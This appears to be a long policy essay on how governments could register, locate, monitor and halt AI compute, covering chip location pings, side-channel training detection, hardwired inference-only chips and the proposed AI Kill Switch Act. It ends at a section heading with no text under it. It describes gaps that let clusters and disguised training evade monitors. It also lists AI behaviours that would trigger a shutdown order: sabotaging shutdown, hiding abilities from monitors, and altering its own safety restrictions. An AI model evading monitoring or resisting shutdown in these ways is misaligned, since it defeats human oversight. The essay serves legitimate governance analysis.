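A handful of companies would account for most of the register. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Pilz and colleagues' 2025 study of 500 AI supercomputers found about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China, though the sample included only part of the world's chips.

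Most AI chips would be easy to register because the five companies own 71% of the total, measured in H100-equivalents. The other 29% comes to almost 6 million H100-equivalents. Some of these belong to other large companies, which officials could also find quickly. The rest would be harder to find, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many are in small clusters.

A list of chip owners would not show who is training what. As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Officials would also need the cloud companies to report their large customers. Banks similarly check customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and American authorities fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to do so properly.

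In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes requiring whoever has custody of AI chips to report how much computation the chips perform, first to a national agency and later to an international one. The international agency could lower the legal limit on computation as training methods improved.

Existing reporting duties fall well short of this. The EU AI Act sets compute thresholds for models, so regulators learn about a developer's training run but not where the world's chips are. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and size of very large AI clusters, which would have begun an American register, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department has also proposed making American cloud companies vet their foreign customers. In November 2026 it issued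 a rule that is a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from using clusters large enough to train advanced models (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

### Checking where a chip is

Owners can resell or smuggle chips after declaring them, so officials need some way to check the register. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, offers three methods: inspectors visit the site, the company attests to the location, or the chip reports its own position when it connects to a network. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the last method, known as pinging, is the toughest.

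A ping can check a chip's location without relying on the owner's word. In one well-known design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, making the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not pass for a chip there unless someone had extracted its key and put it in another device.

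This check can show which country a chip is in, which is what export control needs. A government that wanted to enforce a halt would still need inspectors to find out which building the chip is in and how many other chips are there.

The industry's public statements conflict with its reported private ones on whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about his account. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that the ping would also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia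 dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Congress had not passed the Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had given it. The defence bill would also include two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling their better chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had commented on the bills but not endorsed them.

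At the end of November 2026, Nvidia also announced, on its own initiative, that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are and support government audits.

None of this amounts to the register a halt would need. The Act covers chips that leave the United States, but most chips, and the companies a halt would have to stop first, are inside the country. The Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence and check it before connecting.

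### Searching for undeclared clusters

Some owners would not declare their chips. Officials could find the largest hidden clusters by their electricity use. One H100 draws about 700 watts, and a site with 100,000 of them has substations, transmission lines and waste heat that satellites can detect. Sixteen H100s need only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, so a cluster that small would be harder to find this way.

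The next table shows how Scher and colleagues would search for clusters of each size within a country, and by when. They assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities find it by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, inspections |
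| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, inspections |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | Interviews, sting operations, payments to owners |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Sting operations, payments to owners |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know the largest sites already and could find clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For smaller clusters, investigators would use ordinary police methods, such as posing as buyers or sellers of chips and interviewing the technicians who install cooling systems. To check on foreign governments, inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one.

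The treaty gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but the plan allows two years for clusters of fewer than 100. In two years, a cluster of just under 100 chips could complete six training runs of 10^24 FLOP. This may not matter much at first, because Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained at this scale with 2025 methods to be dangerous, but it would matter more as methods improved.

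### The limits in the draft agreement

A developer who wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Training with less than 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. Developers could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train an existing model. This limit is for the 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments could not recall those with published weights, but could still prevent large changes to them.

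Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute, which is easier to measure. They set the threshold for their ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025, because nobody knows where the danger begins and they wanted a margin for better methods. The threshold is a tenth of the 10^25 operations in the House version of the Sanders bill. They call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

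The cluster limit follows from these thresholds. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so people with unregistered chips could train small models but would find a prohibited run impractical. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so a hobbyist would not exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8, though smaller clusters are harder to find.

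Consolidation would then bring everything above the limit into monitored sites. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where they are and keep serving customers once inspectors had installed cameras and other security equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them into larger facilities. They could keep ownership of the chips and use them over the internet, much as cloud customers do now, or sell them to the government. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

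The chips would be moved because inspectors can't yet monitor them from a distance. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that secure remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they think the only alternative to gathering the chips is destroying them.

### The Pause Button design

A group of mostly independent researchers has proposed a system that relies less on moving chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call it a "Compute Pause Button" and identify three places where governments could intervene:

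- Technical: chips would carry built-in limits, for example on how much computation they may perform without a new licence.
- Traceability: governments would follow chipmaking equipment, finished chips and cloud customers through the whole supply chain.
- Regulatory: governments would use export controls and cap the number of chips that manufacturers may produce.

For each of these, the design separates setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, just as a tax system has a tax code, payroll deductions and audits. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a pause would probably collapse without all three. Export controls achieve little if nobody can see where chips go, and officials who can see a violation also need the power to stop it.

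Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central database would record every later owner, location and declared use. The system would flag a chip registered to one laboratory if it began reporting from another region. Customs officers could seize unregistered chips, and suppliers could refuse to update their software. Governments could also set production quotas for chips, and raise or lower them as they learned more about the risks. The proposed model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances.

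Scher and colleagues would also track and sometimes limit production, but they put much more effort into finding chips that people already own. Even a perfect record of new chips would leave a dangerous stock of old ones unrecorded. The Pause Button's built-in limits would also miss most existing chips, which lack the necessary hardware. But governments could phase in these limits with each new generation of chips, and would not have to collect privately owned hardware within months.

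### How many chips are already missing

Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, but they cite no evidence for the figure. In a statement quoted by Infobae, Nvidia called the known diversion of American chips insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws.

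Both sides could be right. One million smuggled H100-equivalents would be 5% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, and 100,000 would be 0.5%. Those shares are small to a company worried about its reputation or an official comparing the two countries' total compute. But even 100,000 is a lot to a government enforcing a limit on training, because a group that gathered that many in one place could carry out the frontier training run in the earlier example. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes them harder to gather but also harder to find.

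The width of this range is a reason to create a register. Officials who don't know within a factor of ten how many chips have gone missing could not assure anyone that a halt was working.

### Which steps can come before a decision to halt

A register of AI chips requires companies to report information they mostly already have. The five largest owners could do this with little effort, and they would lose only some secrecy. Supporters of export controls, who often oppose slowing American companies, need most of the same information.

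Consolidation is much more expensive. Suppose 2% of the 20 million chips (an invented share) sit in clusters so small that governments would require the owners to move the chips. Buying those 400,000 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost about $12.5 billion, roughly 150 times the yearly budget that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. Letting owners keep their chips would cost the government less, but somebody would have to build facilities with enough space, power and security to hold them.

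The government would also interfere with private property. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, its constitutional power to take property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation. Owners would probably dispute the price, and lawsuits over thousands of small clusters could easily take longer than the 120 days in the draft treaty.

A country that consolidated alone would also make itself more vulnerable. Chips in a few known places are easier for inspectors to monitor and for an enemy to disable. Scher and colleagues count both as benefits, because the threat of attack deters countries from breaking the agreement. But Washington and Beijing would each want the other to go first, and neither could rely on voluntary declarations, because each would assume the other was hiding chips. Barnett adds that even an honest government would find it hard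 to prove that its military sites contain no secret clusters.

The tracking rules that the United States is now writing do little to solve this. All three bills are meant to keep chips or chipmaking machines from China, and the location data would go to American officials. This would help them track American exports, but China would learn nothing about American data centres. Chinese companies that switch to Huawei chips would also drop out of the American records, so stricter controls could leave the United States knowing less about China's compute.

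Several steps make sense whether or not anyone orders a halt. The United States could require owners to report domestic clusters above 1,000 chips, which Scher and colleagues think countries should monitor even before a treaty takes effect. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers. Governments could test satellite searches on data centres of known size, pay for research on location checks, and avoid building secret data centres. The ban on larger unmonitored clusters, the forced moves and the inspectors' veto over training runs would have to wait for a decision to restrict AI development.

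Washington and Beijing could also exchange information before agreeing on any limit. In one stage of the path Scher and colleagues outline, the two governments would confidentially tell each other every year where their data centres for the most consequential AI systems are and how much capacity they have, and would give notice of very large training runs. Each could compare the other's declarations with its own satellite images to learn how far to trust them. Neither would have to move chips or stop a training run.

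## Checking what chips are used for, and chips that cannot train

If Washington and Beijing exchanged declarations, each would know where the other's chips are, but not what they are being used for. A halt that spares existing AI services has to let data centres keep serving customers while stopping them from training new models, and the same chips can do both. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a pause by ordering that all compute be used for inference, but this works only if someone can distinguish inference from training.

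Training leaves traces because the chips have to work closely together. After each training step, every chip has to share its results with every other before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system. Inference requires much less data exchange between chips and leaves the weights unchanged. So an inspector can look for heavy traffic between chips, power use that rises and falls with the training steps, or outputs that the declared model could not have produced.

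These differences may not last. Much of post-training now consists of a model attempting tasks while software scores the results, and most of that work is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of the methods. The working paper, mostly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and assumes that some states are determined to cheat. It describes six largely independent layers of verification.

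| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected log of its work | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
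| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure activity, and secured computers re-run samples of the work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
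| National intelligence | Each side spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought a full version of any one layer could be enough to verify an agreement, and they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expected that cheats could get round the three technical layers until research had advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation. Researchers have since built and tested parts of the technical layers.

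### Licences that lapse

Some proposals would make the chip itself enforce a limit. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined this approach in its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a related proposal from that year, in which a small extra processor would hold a cryptographic certificate that a regulator has to renew periodically. If a chip stops when its certificate lapses, a government can carry out a halt by issuing no more certificates, without having to reach the chip or send it an order.

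But a licence of this kind limits how much work a chip does, not what kind. Unless the chip can also recognise training, withdrawing licences to halt training would cut off customers too. Most chips in use also lack the hardware for such licences, as they do for the Pause Button's built-in limits. Whoever controlled the certificates could disable a large share of the world's AI services, so hackers would have a good reason to attack the system, and a repressive government could use it against projects it disliked. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make misuse harder but could also let one party block a halt.

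### Recognising training from outside

The best published result on recognising training comes from a single chip. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a coil around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second. The 930 recordings, each five seconds long, covered the chip working with 17 language models and running 25 kinds of software unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was distinguishable mainly when the chip updated the weights.

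An outside observer can take these measurements without the operator's help, whereas an operator can falsify the chip's own activity reports. But the 97% figure is for an operator who is hiding nothing, and a treaty would require knowing how the method performs against one who is hiding something. Gargiulo recorded 680 more traces of four attempts to disguise training as inference. This is the right kind of test, but it still involved only one chip.

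Even at 97% accuracy, inspectors who took one reading from each of 10,000 chips used as declared would mislabel about 300, some of them as training. They could reduce these errors by analyzing many chips together, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips synchronized.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the harder case, in which one meter covers an entire data centre. The paper models a site where one dominant training run shares the power supply with smaller training and fine-tuning runs, and compares it with the same site when inference has replaced the dominant run. The smaller runs complicate detection because they produce their own weak rhythms in the range that inspectors would search.

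Inspectors could also use readings from inside the chips. One earlier method recognised inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but collecting its data made the workloads take 13 to 54 times as long. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier meant to avoid this delay by using readings available to ordinary software. The paper points out that many proposals for regulating compute assume, without saying so, that someone can already tell when a developer is training a model.

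### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can check what a developer's chips are used for by repeating some of the work it declares. The developer names the model it is running, and devices on the network record what goes in and comes out. Inspectors then pick a sample of the recorded inputs, run the declared model on a computer they trust, and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

The comparison is hard because AI chips round numbers and split up calculations in ways that can make the same model give slightly different answers. A dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on these differences, or hide information in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and its successor, the H100. If that works in a real data centre, the check becomes pass or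 fail.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a design for the recording devices. They would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and pass on only hashes, short codes that inspectors can match against data without being able to read it. The design covers only collecting the evidence, and other systems would have to re-run the work and decide whether it broke a rule.

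Inspectors also have to check that a data centre is doing no undeclared work. They can estimate how many chips the declared inference would keep busy and compare this with the number running. If this comparison is accurate to within 5% in a data centre with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier training example, up to 5,000 chips could be doing something else. Those chips would need about five and a half years to match the earlier frontier training run, but less than a week to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. This check could therefore be good enough to enforce a halt on frontier training but nearly useless for enforcing a stricter one.

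*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post by a researcher who spent about a week on the question, concludes that the prototypes of the time would probably not work. The author wanted at least one of three improvements:

- accounting for more than 95% of a data centre's computation or memory;
- wiping the machines' memory every few minutes;
- re-running outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could hide anything, compared with about 1% in the prototypes.

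The author thought any of these would probably delay training with current methods by at least a year, but was much less sure this would hold if AI systems were by then rapidly inventing new methods. After talking to more people, the author became more hopeful and now thinks re-running outputs and accounting for memory could probably be made to work at short notice. Nobody had yet demonstrated either to the required standard.

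### Inspectors, seals and switched-off chips

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for any of this. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and the ability to read but not change internal messages and work logs. Training a frontier model involves many people and a lot of writing, so it would be hard to train one secretly at a company that had let the inspectors in.

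Chinese inspectors reading an American company's internal messages would learn a great deal about how to build better models, which Washington is trying hard to keep Chinese companies from learning. Inspectors also can inspect only the laboratories they know about.

Milder checks on exported chips could start sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where chips are, whether their users are legitimate and what the chips are used for. The Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. The methods are designed for export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald say they could also help monitor an international agreement.

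If none of the more sophisticated methods is ready, governments can switch chips off. Inspectors could cut the power, put tamper-evident seals on the racks, and monitor electricity use. It would be obvious if a large site began training again. As an intermediate step, according to the post on slowing training, governments could remove the fast cables between racks or cap the speed of the connections within a year, but limiting communication probably wouldn't slow training much by itself.

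Switching chips off gives a state the least room to cheat, as long as inspectors have found all the chips. It is also the most expensive option. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 idle H100s are $3.1 billion of hardware earning nothing, and everyone who used them for inference would have to find other chips. That expense would probably make a government hesitate to order a halt.

### Paying for better tools in advance

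The Institute for Progress wants to avoid leaving governments with that choice. Six of its 23 recommendations are about verification:

- CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to build prototypes and put them into use.
- The consortium would set up clusters of AI hardware where government, companies and nonprofits could test their methods.
- CAISI would run prize competitions with money from philanthropists.
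- The consortium would arrange the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
- Two federal research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would start research programmes.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways of monitoring compute that need no cooperation from the other side.

The data centre is the most interesting item because, once running, it would show whether taps, sensors and re-running can work together without slowing customers' requests or exposing a company's model. Each method above solves part of the problem, and most tests have covered one part at a time.

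Some of this work has begun without the government consortium. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These are the developers' own descriptions, and neither project is near the scale of a frontier data centre. Still, the field most needs independent attackers who publish failures, because a method tested only on honest operators gives a treaty negotiator very little evidence that it would catch cheating.

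However well funded an American programme is, Chinese officials would have little reason to trust sensors that CAISI and American companies designed, and Washington would not trust a Chinese tap inside an American data centre. Both sides would have to examine the same devices. Amodo's article cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing could sensibly start with a similar experiment on one data centre in each country.

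### The hardwired pause

In a working paper from October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere propose a "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models, lasting perhaps ten years. They would change the chips to make the pause easier to check. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, explained the proposal in an interview with Nautilus.

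Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Governments would register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody trained new frontier models on them, and phase them out as the inference-only chips came into service. In a Mint opinion piece, three of the working paper's authors add that some training-capable chips could be kept in "scientific preserves", where researchers would do declared work under international control.

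An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs and specialises in those that inference needs. Some could run only approved models. The extreme version has a model's weights built into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto startup Taalas, which permanently contains a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims that the chip generates text 74 times as fast as an H200 while drawing about 200 watts, though nobody had published independent tests. The HC1 also has some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the model, so it is not completely fixed.

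The HC1 is far from being able to serve a frontier model. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would take about 125 chips. Such chips also make little commercial sense at present, because companies replace their frontier models so often. A pause would change that, since an approved model could stay in use for years.

The rest of the industry is moving towards specialised inference hardware, but not towards chips that cannot train. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and that the chip makers AMD and Cerebras began a partnership in July 2026. In both cases the specialised chips generate the answer while general-purpose chips still process the user's question, so data centres built this way would keep hardware that can train.

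### Could anyone evade it?

Fithian's main argument is that frontier training is hard to hide because of its scale. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in autumn 2026. Training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to the article in Mint, and a cheat would have to convince the world throughout that they were doing something else. Fithian compares this to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of one painting. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

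Building new training-capable chips in secret would be difficult too. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm. China has tried for years to build a complete supply chain and has not succeeded.

Existing chips are the weaker point. Fithian thinks governments could find most of them through sales records and tax returns, because a business that hides $10 million of computers gives up a large tax deduction. That works for American companies, but a secret Chinese or American government project, the sort of cheating that matters most, would not claim deductions.

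Switching to inference-only chips would take time. Epoch AI's estimates imply that makers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If they produced inference-only chips at the same rate, they would need about 15 months to match the 20 million sold by the end of that year. The wait would be longer because the stock has grown since, and companies would first have to design the new chips and prepare to make them. If Taalas's claims of much greater efficiency hold up for large models, the wait would be shorter. Until the old chips were gone, governments would depend on the verification tools described above, which Fithian says are still being developed and will probably take some time to become solid.

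In Gan's model, a pause gets harder to maintain as each side's compute grows. The proposal deals well with this problem because a hardwired pause would stop and then reverse the growth in training-capable chips. It would also avoid most of the compute overhang that other pauses leave.

Better training methods are a bigger threat to a ten-year pause. Suppose going well beyond today's frontier would take a million of today's chips (an invented figure). The table shows how many chips a cheat would need later in the pause, at three of the rates of improvement given earlier.

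| Yearly cut in the compute needed | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 19,000 chips | 380 chips |
| 3 times | 4,100 chips | 17 chips |
| 10 times | 10 chips | Fewer than 1 |

At the middle rate, a cheat who had kept back 0.02% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have enough after five years. Progress would probably slow during the pause, because researchers would have far fewer chips to test ideas, but AI systems running on inference-only chips could still find new methods. The halt that Barnett describes would restrict research that could undermine it, including work on general AI capabilities, and a ten-year pause would probably need a similar rule. The article in Mint says a pause could last a decade or more depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient, so the plan could achieve a ten-year pause under favourable conditions.

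The paper lists other difficulties. A pause might fail if the census of existing chips were incomplete or if leaders lost patience, and the companies with approved models could become monopolists. The paper covers only a situation in which the United States and China both want to pause and each needs proof that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

Some people would object to restrictions on what they can do with their own computers. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised this objection to the idea of phones and laptops that cannot train AI. The hardwired pause targets data centre chips, so the objection has little force at first. But if a few dozen chips became enough to train a dangerous model, governments would be tempted to extend the restrictions to ordinary computers.

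The hardwired pause would also be harder to reverse than other halts. Once factories had switched and the old chips were gone, restarting frontier training would require a new stock of chips, which could take years to build. That makes the pause more credible to a rival, but it is a much bigger commitment than keeping a halt in reserve. A government that only wanted the option could pay for the design of inference-only chips and have independent engineers test whether anyone could train on them, while factories kept making ordinary ones.

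## Who has the legal power to order a halt

Sealing racks and switching factories to inference-only chips both require somebody with the authority to make companies comply. American officials have already used export rules to force one developer to withdraw its two newest models, but no federal law clearly lets them tell a company to stop training a model. Most of the bills introduced in 2026 would give them new powers only over models that are already running.

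### How Washington took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, as James reports in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

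The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to the law firm HSF Kramer in *License to Model* (2026), they had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

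Rozenshtein considers three things the rules might cover:

- Model weights fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees, not ordinary users.
- Some answers from a model might count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone carry out a cyberattack.
- Merely using a model over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to change that.

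A control on weights is the only one of these that could affect training. It could keep staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents away from an unfinished model, which would hurt a company that depends on foreign researchers. But the company could continue training with the rest of its staff, and Rozenshtein warns that the control might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

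Anthropic obeyed before any court had reviewed the order. This partly supports Lifland and colleagues, who think the US government could make American companies slow down today with little preparation. A company that needs contracts and goodwill from officials may stop a training run at their request. But a halt lasting months would cost it much more than going 19 days without two models, so it would have more reason to go to court.

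### Stretching the emergency statutes

The president also has emergency powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. A model that an American company trains in Texas is hard to describe as a foreign threat. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign investors, or to the risk that China would steal the weights. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, so judges may be sceptical of a claim that it covers AI training.

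The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require domestic companies to put government orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report large training runs. A president might try to halt a run indirectly by allocating its chips to safety research or to serving customers. But Congress designed the act mainly to increase defence production, and a company would argue that it does not let the president ban production.

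The Communications Act lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. This might cut a data centre off from the internet, but a training run in one building could continue without a connection.

A president could also act without a statute, but the best-known precedent weighs against it. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

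The government could ask a judge to stop a company. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) argues that the courts are the realistic route if a company refuses to shut down a system that has escaped control, and finds that officials could not lawfully cut its power quickly. The paper covers models in service rather than training runs. Training sites are larger and fewer, so the government would at least know whom to sue. But it would still need a legal claim, and no federal law forbids training a powerful model. A state could argue that a dangerous run is a public nuisance, but it would have to persuade a judge of a danger that experts dispute.

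### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the secretary of Homeland Security the power to order large AI companies to shut down their models, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It would also require the companies to keep the technical ability to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

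A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of compute, priced at American cloud rates.
- It offers that technology to others through an online service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The department would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

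It would need to do so because a limit in dollars weakens as methods improve. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 100 days costs $480 million. If the compute needed for the same capability falls 3-fold each year, a similar model costs $160 million after one year and $53 million, which is below the limit, after two. Falling chip prices would lower the cost even faster.

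The revenue condition leaves out a developer that sells nothing, however large its training runs. It may also leave out new models if a court applies the condition to each model separately, because a model released this year has no revenue from last year. The bill as written would also not affect models that anyone can download, according to *AI kill switch bill*, an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website.

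Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, end all access to it, suspend particular users, and shut it down. The department would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred:

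- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

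Only the second requires any harm, and the last is so broad that an AI agent that ignored an instruction and deleted some files might qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The secretary would also have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and report to Congress.

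The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and tell users where possible. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order, so a company could wait months for a ruling while its product was offline.

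Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger fine is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. But a company that earns $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so it could carry on and lose only 18% of its revenue to the fine. To stop a company of that size, the government would probably need the bill's other remedy, a court order requested by the attorney general.

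### Why the act would miss a training run

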